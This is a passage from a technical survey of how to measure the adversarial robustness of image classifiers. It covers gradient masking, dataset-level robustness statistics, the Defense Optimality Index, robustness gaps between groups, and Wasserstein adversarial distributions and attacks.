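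An AOI of 99.6% means that the ensemble nearly matched what its own pool could find with more queries. The true distances for these models are unknown, so the ensemble's distances could be off by more than 0.4%. In UG100, a pool of older attacks came within a few percent of the exact answer, which is some reason for optimism, but the networks were tiny. Removing the Carlini-Wagner attack from that pool made a noticeable difference. Whether adding it to the 2026 pool would lower the frontier is unknown.

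### When a defence hides its gradients

A pool of attacks can fail as a whole if they all rely on the same information. In gradient masking, for example, a defence hides the gradients that attacks need, so the measured distance to the nearest error rises while the true distance stays the same. Defensive distillation had this effect on the attacks that came before Carlini and Wagner's.

An extreme version for the toy classifier would replace every positive margin with +1 and every negative margin with −1. Every prediction would stay the same, so the nearest error would still be 0.2 away from (0.6, 0.8). But the new margin would be flat on both sides of the boundary, so the Carlini-Wagner attack would have no slope to follow. It would stay at the original input and find no error. HopSkipJump uses only predicted labels, so it would work as before.

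One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in AttackBench masks its gradients. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. The table compares the L2 scores of several attacks on this classifier and on the undefended one.

| Attack | AOI, undefended | AOI, masked | Success rate, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 96.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.8% |
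| Fast gradient | 45.5% | 38.6% | 99.1% |
| ALMA | 98.9% | 37.6% | 100% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 1.2% | 98.2% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 0.9% | 100% |

DeepFool and FAB still found errors for almost every image, but at distances so large that their scores fell to about 1%. Someone who used either attack to measure distance to failure would have concluded that the defence worked very well.

The simplest check for this problem is to remove the limit on the size of the change. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can turn any image into one from another class, so an attack that still fails must be at fault. One implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 36.9% of images for the masked classifier, which misclassifies about 34.5% without any attack. Poor implementation can also cause failure, as with a PGD attack that succeeded on only 21.1% of images for the undefended classifier.

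Comparing a crude attack with a more refined one also helps. The fast gradient method computes a single gradient for each ε it tries, and normally finds more distant errors than FAB or DeepFool. On the masked classifier it found closer ones, which suggests that the other attacks moved in the wrong direction because they followed the gradient step by step. Gradient-free attacks, random noise and adversarial examples transferred from another network are similar tests, since any closer error they find proves that the measured distance is too large.

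Passing these checks does not prove that the distance is right, because every method tried may have missed the same errors. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients. Attacks that don't use gradients could join the pool, because computing the frontier requires only a distance for each image.

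## Summarising distance to failure over a dataset

An attack gives one distance per input, so describing a whole classifier requires combining these distances. The method of combining them can change which of two classifiers looks more robust.

Take five correctly classified inputs with distances to failure of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

- The mean distance is 2.0/5 = 0.4.
- The median, the middle value, is 0.2.
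- The share of inputs that fail within 0.2 is 3/5 = 60%.
- The robustness-perturbation curve starts at 100% and drops to 80% at 0.1, 40% at 0.2, 20% at 0.5 and zero at 1.0.

The area under the curve is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the mean. The area always equals the mean because each input adds to the height of the curve only up to its own distance. The mean is also the Wasserstein distance between the dataset and its adversarial distribution.

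The mean here is twice the median because one input lies far from any error. Doubling that input's distance to 2.0 would raise the mean to 0.6 and leave the median at 0.2. Real distances often have a long upper tail like this. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used a verifier to find distances for 12 MNIST networks. For 11 of them, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve and the mean exceeds the median. Most of the adversarially trained networks they studied did not fit this pattern.

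*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for an attack with no limit on the size of the change, and the curve as the most useful plot.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues proposed two statistics that ignore all distances above a chosen ε. If d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted label, they are:

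adversarial frequency = probability that d(x) ≤ ε
adversarial severity = mean of d(x) over the inputs with d(x) ≤ ε

For the five inputs and ε = 0.2, the frequency is 60% and the severity is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.167. A smaller severity is worse because the errors lie closer to the inputs.

The two statistics can rank classifiers in opposite orders. The table shows an example, again with ε = 0.2.

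| Classifier | Distances | Frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 20% | 0.01 |
| B | 0.18, 0.19, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 60% | 0.19 |

A is more robust by frequency because it fails on only one input within the budget, but B is more robust by severity because a tiny change is enough to make A fail on that input.

Severity can get worse when a classifier improves. Suppose retraining moved the two errors at 0.2 in the five-input example out to 0.3 and left the others unchanged. The frequency would improve from 60% to 20%, but the severity would worsen from 0.167 to 0.1 because only the closest error would still count. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important statistic in most cases and use severity to distinguish between networks with similar frequencies.

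They also found opposite rankings in practice. They fine-tuned an MNIST network on adversarial examples from the L-BFGS attack, and separately on examples from their own attack, which uses linear programming to search the region around an input where the network is linear. They then measured each network with both attacks, under L∞ with ε set to 20 of the 255 brightness levels. Severity is in brightness levels.

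| Network | Frequency, L-BFGS | Severity, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear programming | Severity, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 11.9 | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 10.9 | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 12.2 | 5.03% | 11.7 |

Whichever attack was used, the fine-tuned network with the lower frequency had the worse severity. Each fine-tuned network had the lowest frequency under the attack that had supplied its training examples, so testing it only with that attack would have made it look more robust than it was. The choice of attack mattered more than the fine-tuning did. For the original network, linear programming gave a frequency more than five times as high as L-BFGS did, and even that may be an underestimate.

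### Inputs that are already wrong and attacks that fail

Siedel and colleagues record a distance of zero for an input that the classifier already gets wrong. Bastani and colleagues measure how far an input is from a change in the predicted label, so they give the same input a positive distance, although that change might correct the mistake.

Leaving these inputs out can make a worse classifier look better. Suppose a second classifier has the same distances as the first, except that it already misclassifies the first input. Its distances are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.38. Without the zero, the mean is 0.475, which is higher than the first classifier's 0.4.

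Keeping the zeros avoids this problem but mixes two properties. The mean of 0.38 is the accuracy, 80%, times the mean distance over the correctly classified inputs, 0.475. Reporting both factors shows whether a low mean comes from inputs that are already misclassified or from correctly classified inputs with misclassified points nearby. But the mean over correctly classified inputs may cover different images for two classifiers, as Bosman, Münz and colleagues point out in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*. They leave misclassified images out of their distributions but count them when they calculate the share of images classified correctly at each ε.

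When an attack fails on an image, that image's distance to failure remains unknown. Siedel and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and found no misclassified point for 4% of 500 images. They assigned those images the largest distance found for any other image.

Suppose the attack fails on the fifth input of the example, whose true distance is 1.0. Dropping that input lowers the mean from 0.4 to 0.25. Replacing its distance with the largest remaining one, 0.5, gives a mean of 0.3. Both means are too low because the missing distance was the largest. But if misleading gradients had caused the attack to fail on the input with distance 0.1, dropping it would have raised the mean to 0.475, and replacing its distance with 1.0 would have raised the mean to 0.58.

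Failed attacks affect the median and the curve less. If the fifth input counts as infinitely far away, the median is still 0.2, and the curve is correct up to 1.0, where it stays at 20% instead of dropping to zero. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports medians, and notes that a median can become infinite if the attack fails on more than half of the inputs. Under L∞, the mean can also be kept finite by counting each failure as 1. This is a valid but loose upper bound, because pixels lie between 0 and 1 and so any misclassified image is at most 1 away.

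### How rankings change with the budget

Many studies report only the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right at one perturbation budget ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* found that 12 of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for a single budget. It then compared classifiers on CIFAR-10 at three common L∞ budgets. The table shows the share of test images that each classifier got wrong under attack.

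| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin maximisation with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin maximisation for several distances | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training was the best of the four methods at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last, by one point, at 8/255.

These figures come from PGD, which may have missed more errors on some classifiers than on others. A verifier avoids that problem. Of two MNIST networks that Bosman, Münz and colleagues verified, one led 94.8% to 93.9% at ε = 0.012 but trailed 40.4% to 71.9% at ε = 0.04. The lead at ε = 0.012 is only nine images in 1,000, so the networks were practically tied at that budget.

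A budget can also be too large to separate two classifiers. Siedel and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on randomly altered images. The second had about twice the mean L∞ distance to failure, 0.0102 against 0.0052. At the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, their accuracies were 1.4% and 0%, so accuracy at that budget shows almost no difference between them.

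Scionis and colleagues ranked a larger set of 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L∞.

Some of these changes in rank may be between models that are almost tied. Each model is close to its ordinary accuracy at very small budgets, and most are close to zero at very large ones, so a few images can change the order. Scionis and colleagues also observed only one pair of models whose L∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget.

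### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) in July 2026 to rank models without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance to failure that any model in the pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one, and its curve is the defense frontier. The index is

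DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defense frontier

with both areas running from zero to the distance at which the frontier reaches zero.

Since the area under a curve equals the mean distance, the index is the model's mean distance divided by the imaginary model's, with misclassified images counted as zero. Ranking models by DOI therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance. Adding a model to the pool can change the other models' scores but not their order.

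The index is also sensitive to distant errors, as the mean is. Let C be the classifier from the five-input example, and let D be a classifier with a distance of 0.3 on all five inputs. The frontier distances are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.48. C scores 0.4/0.48 = 83%, and D scores 0.3/0.48 = 62.5%. C scores higher because its nearest errors are far away on two inputs, but at a budget of 0.2 it gets only 40% of the inputs right, while D gets all of them right.

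Scionis and colleagues calculated the index for all 30 models under L0, L1, L2 and L∞, using 1,000 images per model and the distances found by their largest attack ensemble. The top CIFAR-10 model under L∞ scored 87.7% but came 16th of 20 under L2, so a ranking without a perturbation budget still depends on the distance measure. The amount of computation mattered less, as the order of the models was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image in six of the eight combinations of dataset and distance.

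They also suggest using curves to reject weak models with fewer queries. Suppose a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve, so it will stay below the established model's measured curve. However, the established model's true curve may also be lower than the measured one.

### The case for a single budget

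Using a single budget makes results easy to compare. Siedel and colleagues prefer mean distances but acknowledge that accuracies are comparable when the attack and budget are fixed. A single budget also removes the need to assign a distance to inputs on which the attack fails, although the attack may have missed a misclassified point within the budget.

A budget can also represent the limit on what an attacker can do. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, the relevant figure is the share of inputs that withstand such changes, and it doesn't matter how far a distance exceeds 8/255. In the example above, D is the better classifier against an attacker limited to 0.2, despite its lower DOI. The mean also gives the most weight to the largest distances, where the altered image is most likely to have changed its true class. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from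 a global perspective* argues for using whole curves but accepts that people still need some way to judge whether a change is small, especially when curves cross.

However, it found no published reasons for the budgets in common use. Developers can also train a classifier to pass at one particular budget. The curves for two classifiers trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to withstand L∞ changes of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. Training may have moved the boundary only just past the budget. Publishing the curve next to the result for a justified budget keeps the results comparable and shows whether accuracy collapses just beyond that budget.

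### Comparing groups within a dataset

An average over a dataset can hide differences between groups. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley et al., 2020) uses the term "robustness bias" for cases where one group's inputs lie significantly closer to the decision boundary than the rest, or significantly farther from it. Two groups can have the same accuracy and still differ in this way, in which case a small change to the inputs, accidental or malicious, would cause more errors in one group than in the other.

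Their first measure is the difference between the shares of two groups that lie farther than some distance τ from the boundary. To avoid choosing τ, they then compare the areas under the groups' curves:

σ = (area for the group − area for the rest) / area for the rest

A negative σ means the group is less robust. If the inputs at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 in the example formed one group and those at 0.5 and 1.0 the other, the mean distances would be 0.167 and 0.75, and σ for the first group would be −0.78.

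Nanda and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (once with its 100 classes and once with 20 broader ones), and two collections of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. The task for the face photographs was to predict a person's age group, which they call a flawed task with many ethical concerns. They divided the data by class and, for faces, by gender or race, which gave 151 groups. They estimated distances for five standard types of image network with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

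Nanda and colleagues found differences between groups in almost all cases. On UTKFace, photographs labelled "Black" and those of people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust in every model, while those labelled "Asian" and those of children under 15 tended to be more robust. Other groups, such as people aged 15 to 25, were more robust in some models and less robust in others. They conclude that the gaps depend on both the data and the model.

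Because σ counts misclassified inputs as zero, part of a gap between groups may reflect accuracy instead of distance. If a classifier correctly classifies 60% of one group and 75% of the rest, σ is −0.2 even if the correctly classified inputs in both groups have the same mean distance. This could matter for the face data, since the networks' overall accuracy was only about 70% on UTKFace and 50% on Adience.

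### Whether attack error can create a false gap

An attack that overestimates every distance by 10% leaves σ unchanged because the factor cancels out, but an uneven error doesn't cancel. Suppose every input in two groups has a true distance of 0.2, but the attack returns 0.26 for one group because the boundary near it is more curved. That group would appear 30% more robust than the other. The same error could hide a real difference between groups.

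Nanda and colleagues checked their method on logistic regression, a linear classifier for which they could calculate distances exactly. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack each gave σ the correct sign for 125 of the 151 groups, or 83%. The exact σ was on average 0.19 higher than the Carlini-Wagner estimate, and the difference had a standard deviation of about 0.24. A measured gap of 10% or 20% could therefore easily be an artefact. The errors are surprisingly large for a linear classifier, where the nearest misclassified point is easiest to find, and their cause is unclear.

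On the neural networks, the two attacks gave σ the same sign in 708 of 755 comparisons (94%). Both attacks follow gradients and can make the same mistakes, so this is weaker support than it seems. Randomised smoothing, which gives a lower bound on distance by averaging a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input, gave the same sign as the Carlini-Wagner attack 73% of the time for UTKFace and 54% for CIFAR-100. Chance would give about 50%. Nanda and colleagues caution against relying on this comparison because smoothing measures an altered version of the classifier.

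The error of the Carlini-Wagner attack can vary between models. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) introduced another attack whose median L2 distance on an adversarially trained MNIST network was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On some other networks the two attacks gave similar results. If the error varied as much between groups within one model, it could produce a large false gap between their measured distances.

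Some gaps are real, however. Bosman, Münz and colleagues used a verifier instead of an attack to measure distances in three MNIST networks, with 100 test images for each of the ten digits. They found that the distributions of distances differed significantly between digits within the same network. The networks were small, and one image could take several verification runs of up to an hour each.

For larger networks, using several attacks reduces the risk of finding a false gap between groups. If adding attacks shrinks the gap, attack error probably caused part of it. If the average proven lower bound for one group exceeds the average attack distance for the other, the first group is farther from failure on average.

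## From closest points to an adversarial distribution

A distance measures how far an input is from an error, but doesn't give the error's location. If we also keep the nearest misclassified points, each with the label of the input it came from, they form a second dataset, the adversarial distribution, on which the classifier is always wrong.

### Moving every input to its nearest error

The dataset consists of N labelled inputs (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), each with probability 1/N. The map T sends each pair (x, y) to the misclassified point nearest x, paired with the same label y. Ties between logits count as errors, so a nearest misclassified point exists whenever the classifier can be wrong. If the classifier already gets an input wrong, T leaves it unchanged, because the input is its own nearest misclassified point. The adversarial distribution is the pushforward of the dataset under T, which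 gives probability 1/N to each T(xᵢ, yᵢ).

In the toy classifier with margin 3a + 4b − 4, the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.51, 0.68) lie at L2 distances of 0.2 and 0.05 from the boundary, and both have the same nearest misclassified point, (0.48, 0.64). A dataset of these two inputs therefore has an adversarial distribution with a single point. The distances cannot be recovered from that point alone, so anyone who stores an adversarial distribution should store the original inputs with it.

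One can approximate the adversarial distribution by running the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on every input with κ = 0 and keeping the original labels. The attack points may lie farther from the inputs than the nearest errors do, and an input on which the attack fails has no point.

### When several errors tie for nearest

Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness a, and the margin is 0.04 − (a − 0.5)². At a = 0.5, the nearest errors are 0.3 and 0.7, both 0.2 away. T can map the image to either point, or to one of the two at random, and each option gives a different adversarial distribution with the same distances.

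Ties for the closest misclassified point are rare for L2 but common for L0. On the toy classifier, changing either number in the input (0.6, 0.8) can cause an error. Any b up to 0.55 works if a stays at 0.6, and any a up to about 0.267 works if b stays at 0.8. All these points are tied at an L0 distance of 1 from the input.

Theorists handle ties between equally close misclassified points in two ways. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) let the attacker choose each input's destination at random. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) pick one of the tied points by a fixed rule. An attack also returns one of the tied points, but which one can depend on where the attack starts, so two runs can find the same distance for every input and still return different points.

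### Other meanings of the phrase

Researchers also use "adversarial distribution", or close variants of it, for four other things.

In its broadest use, the term "adversarial distribution" covers the outputs of any attack, which researchers compare statistically with clean data. Such a distribution depends on the attack and its settings. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two samples, and reported that a test could detect adversarial examples even in small sets. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) repeated the test with targeted Carlini-Wagner points, and the test failed on CIFAR images even with 10,000 of them. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) traced such failures to how earlier work had applied the test.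 They replaced its fixed measure of similarity with a learned one, tuned it for sensitivity and allowed for dependence between adversarial examples. With these changes, the test separated adversarial from clean data.

In work on distributional robustness, such as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025), "adversarial distribution" means the most harmful distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. The limit on distance usually leaves some inputs unmoved, so the classifier still gets part of the distribution right.

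A third meaning concerns a single input. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples, usually one per input. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, replaced that one example with a learned distribution of changes. In their simplest version, each pixel changes by

δ = ε · tanh(u)

where u follows a bell curve with a learned mean and width, so no change exceeds ε. They choose the means and widths to maximise the expected loss plus λ times the entropy, a measure of spread. Without the entropy term the distribution would collapse to one point, because an average loss can never exceed the largest loss in the region. With it, samples for the same image lay 1.95 apart on average in L2 distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Nothing in the objective favours changes smaller than ε.

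*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also defines an adversarial distribution around one input. The classifier gets samples from this noise distribution wrong with at least a guaranteed probability. An attacker can draw new examples from it without testing each one, but some may be correctly classified.

### Why the mean distance is a Wasserstein distance

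The Wasserstein-p distance W_p measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Its p-th power is the smallest possible average of (distance moved)ᵖ. When labels are fixed, the distance between points with different labels is set to infinity, so only the inputs can change.

Call a distribution always-failing if the classifier gets every point in it wrong. The nearest always-failing distribution to a dataset P satisfies

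W_p(P, nearest always-failing distribution)ᵖ = average of d(xᵢ, E)ᵖ

and the adversarial distribution is one that attains this minimum. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any always-failing distribution and any way of moving the dataset to it at finite cost. Labels stay fixed, so all the probability that leaves xᵢ arrives at points that are errors for the label yᵢ.
2. Each of those points is at least d(xᵢ, E) away from xᵢ. The average cost is therefore at least the average of d(xᵢ, E)ᵖ, even if the probability at xᵢ splits between several destinations.
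3. Moving each xᵢ to its nearest misclassified point costs exactly that average, and the result is always-failing. No always-failing distribution can be closer.

For the five inputs from the previous section, with distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the Wasserstein-1 distance is their mean, 0.4. The Wasserstein-2 distance is larger, √(1.34/5) ≈ 0.52, because squaring gives more weight to the distant errors. As p grows, the Wasserstein-p distance approaches 1.0, the largest of the five.

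The first step fails if labels can change freely. Suppose a classifier assigns class A to brightnesses below 0.5 and class B to those above, and the dataset contains an A at 0.4 and a B at 0.6. Each is 0.1 from its nearest error. Swapping the two labels makes the classifier wrong on both without changing either image. A Wasserstein distance that ignored labels would therefore be zero, although the true mean distance to failure is 0.1.

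Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) note in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* that researchers seldom train classifiers to maximise this mean distance. An earlier analysis found that this distance tends to fall as accuracy rises.

### What attack points do to the equality

With attack points in place of the nearest errors, the equality becomes a chain of upper bounds:

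average of d(xᵢ, E)ᵖ ≤ W_p(P, attack points)ᵖ ≤ average of (attack distance)ᵖ

The left inequality holds because the attack points form a distribution on which the classifier always fails, provided the attack succeeds on every input. The right inequality holds because moving each input to its attack point is one way to turn the dataset into the attack points, though another way might require less movement on average. If an attack overestimates all five distances by 10%, the average attack distance is 0.44 instead of 0.4.

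The middle quantity can be strictly smaller than the one on the right. Suppose two inputs with the same label have brightnesses 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier gets every brightness wrong that is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. An attack with a bad starting point might move 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.3, an average distance of 0.3. Swapping the two destinations reduces the average to 0.1, which is the true mean distance to failure. The swap is allowed because an attack point found for one input is an error for every input with the same label, so it also gives an upper bound on their distances to failure. Swapping will seldom help with photographs, since two different photographs are usually much farther apart than a photograph and its adversarial example.

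### Making only some inputs fail

An attacker who can move inputs only a limited distance on average would start with those closest to an error. To make 40% of the five inputs fail with the least movement, the attacker moves the two at distances 0.1 and 0.2 and leaves the other three in place. The average distance moved across all five is (0.1 + 0.2)/5 = 0.06.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved that this greedy procedure gives the highest possible error rate for any Wasserstein-1 budget. The procedure solves a fractional knapsack problem, in which the budget may run out partway through an item. With an average budget of 0.05, the total for the five inputs is 0.25. Moving the first input uses 0.1. The remaining 0.15 is three quarters of the 0.2 needed to move the next input, so that input moves with probability 3/4 and the error rate is 1.75/5 = 35%.

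The same procedure works for other values of p if we raise each distance and the budget to the p-th power. As p approaches infinity, the average budget becomes a limit on each input, as in an ordinary fixed-budget attack. The table shows the worst error rates for the five inputs.

| Budget | Average distance (p = 1) | Average squared distance (p = 2) | Limit on each input (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
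| 0.05 | 35% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 89% | 60% |

An attacker limited to an average change of 0.1 causes three times as many errors as one limited to a change of 0.1 on each input. The inputs at 0.2 are beyond the per-input limit, but the attacker can reach them under the average limit by leaving the inputs at 0.5 and 1.0 unchanged. Describing a model as "robust at 0.1" therefore means little without specifying whether the limit applies to each input or to the average.

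Ho-Nguyen and Wright also express the result through conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst part of a distribution. Here it is the mean of the smallest distances. The worst error rate is at most ρ exactly when

ρ × (mean of the smallest share ρ of the distances) ≥ budget

For ρ = 40%, the smallest distances are 0.1 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.15, and 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 as before. For ρ = 60%, the product is 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.1. Here 0.6 and 0.167 are the adversarial frequency and severity of Bastani and colleagues at ε = 0.2, so their product is the average distance, over all inputs, needed to make every input within ε of a misclassified point fail.

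For very small budgets, the error rate depends only on the input closest to an error. It equals the budget divided by 0.1 until the input at 0.1 has moved completely, which takes an average budget of 0.02. If that input were 0.01 from an error instead, a budget of 0.002 would be enough for a 20% error rate. A single mislabelled or unusual input can therefore determine the error rate at small budgets.

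### Limits on each input and limits on the average

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, used a similar pushforward to study how well robustness carries over from training data to new data. Their map sends each input to the point with the largest loss in a fixed neighbourhood around it. They proved that the classifier's expected loss under attack equals its ordinary expected loss on the distribution of moved inputs. They also proved that if no input can move farther than ε, this distribution is within Wasserstein distance ε of the original.

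Their map generally does not choose the nearest error. With cross-entropy loss and an L2 neighbourhood of radius 0.3, it would move the toy input (0.6, 0.8) to (0.42, 0.56), well past the boundary. If the loss is instead 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, all errors in the neighbourhood have equal loss, so the map can choose the nearest one. It can also leave an input in place if there is no error in its neighbourhood. With these choices, the moved distribution is less than ε from the data, because each input moves only as far as its nearest error or not at all.

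Pydi and Jog point out that this approach assumes a measurable function can choose the worst points, so that the resulting probabilities are well defined. That assumption can fail for continuous data, though not for a finite dataset. They let the attacker choose destinations at random and proved that moving each input by at most ε gives the same worst-case loss as a Wasserstein-∞ ball of radius ε. A Wasserstein-p ball of the same radius gives a loss at least as large.

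The five inputs show the gap between the two budgets for one fixed classifier. Pydi and Jog asked whether a gap remains for the best possible classifier, and gave a formula for two equally common classes when each input has a limit of ε:

lowest possible error = ½ · (1 − D)

D is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when we pair each input of one class with an input of the other. If two paired inputs are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the same point, where no classifier can label both correctly.

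In their example, one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other sits entirely at 0. With a budget of 3/4, they report a lowest error of 3/8 under the individual limit and 1/2 under the average budget. This appears to be a slip, because no two inputs are more than 1.5 apart, so D is zero and their formula gives 1/2 in both cases. The two errors do differ with a budget of 1/4. Half of the spread-out class lies more than 0.5 from 0, so the lowest error under the individual limit is 1/4. With an average budget of 1/4 in each class, the attacker can spread both classes evenly between 0 and 0.5, which makes them identical, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

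### Attacks with an average budget

Researchers were slow to use this freedom when attacking neural networks. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2023) observe that even those who trained networks against Wasserstein shifts had tested them with a separate limit on the change to each image. Bai, He and colleagues developed a version of PGD for an average budget. With p = 2, each step moves an image in proportion to how steeply its loss rises, and a projection keeps the whole dataset within the budget.

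The choice of loss was decisive. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image crosses the boundary, so the attack uses budget on images that are already misclassified. Bai and colleagues therefore cut the DLR loss off at zero once an image is misclassified, much as Carlini and Wagner put a floor on f. The table shows the mean accuracy of leading models under each attack. The models come from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. The last three columns use the Wasserstein-2 budget.

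| Distance and budget | AutoAttack, limit on each image | Cross-entropy | DLR | DLR with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| L2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

Under L∞, the attacks without the cut-off left higher accuracy than AutoAttack did. Their budget allowed everything that AutoAttack's did and more, so the higher accuracy means they didn't make full use of it.

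The Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) of Le and colleagues first collects candidate errors for each input, then decides how much probability to move to each one. With one candidate per input, the second step is the knapsack problem above. In general, it is a linear program that has a solution with at most one more point than the dataset has inputs. The candidates may not be the nearest errors, so the error rate WDA finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate.

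They also introduced a search for nearby errors, which treats each of the most likely wrong classes in turn:

1. Take steps of fixed length in the direction that most quickly raises the wrong class's logit relative to the correct one.
2. Stop at the first error.
3. Repeatedly halve the interval between that error and the last correctly classified point.
4. Keep the closest error found for any of the classes.

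On the toy classifier under L∞, steps of 0.05 from (0.6, 0.8) reach the first error at a distance of 0.15. Halving the interval between 0.1 and 0.15 eight times then brings the result to within 0.0002 of the true distance, 1/7. The search has no constant c to tune, but it follows a single path per class and does not go back to look for a closer part of a curved boundary. In the experiments it took up to 16 steps of ε/4, so it could not find errors beyond 4ε. The published procedure does not clip pixels to [0, 1], so some of its points may not be valid images unless the code clips them.

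The next table gives results for one CIFAR-10 network, whose ordinary accuracy is 84.59%, under L∞ perturbations of at most ε = 8/255. Each row uses WDA with a different source of candidates, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Source of candidates | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby-error search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% | 4 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 17.31% | 32.74% | 56.01% | 2 |
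| Wasserstein PGD | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% | 5 |
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% | 104 |

AutoAttack is strongest when each image has its own limit, because then it only matters whether an error lies within ε. With an average budget, the distance to the error also matters, since using less distance on one image leaves more for others. Fixed-budget attacks do not minimize this distance. Le and colleagues partly corrected for this by halving the interval between each attack point and the original image, which lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points.

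At p = 2, the nearby-error search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its mean accuracy on ImageNet was 17.71%, compared with 24.49% for the best alternative. At p = 1, it had the lowest mean accuracy on two of the three datasets. Le and colleagues list the Carlini-Wagner attack, DDN and FMN as possible sources of candidates but did not test them. Those attacks are designed to find close errors, so they would have been a harder comparison.

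Le and colleagues also explain why cross-entropy can mislead. Suppose there are ten classes. If the correct logit is barely above nine equal ones, the classifier is right, but its loss is about log 10 ≈ 2.30. If the correct logit instead ties with one other and the remaining eight are far below, the prediction counts as an error, but the loss is only about log 2 ≈ 0.69. They proved that a loss always ranks classifiers by their worst-case error only if it takes one value for correct answers and a higher one for errors, apart from an offset that depends on the label. In their CIFAR-10 tests, one network had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than a reference network, for all three values of p.

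Each of these attacks shows only a minimum for how far accuracy can fall. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gives a maximum for classifiers that add random noise to each input. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a Wasserstein-1 shift of ε in L2 distance lowers expected accuracy by at most erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, accuracy falls by at most about 8 percentage points. The paper uses the average size of an attack's changes as the Wasserstein distance of the shift. That average is only an upper bound on the distance, as the exchanged destinations above showed, but the guarantee still holds.

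### Transport maps that avoid waste

In September 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues studied an attacker who pays for distance instead of having a fixed budget. The attacker chooses a distribution to maximise

expected loss − λ · W₂(new distribution, data)²

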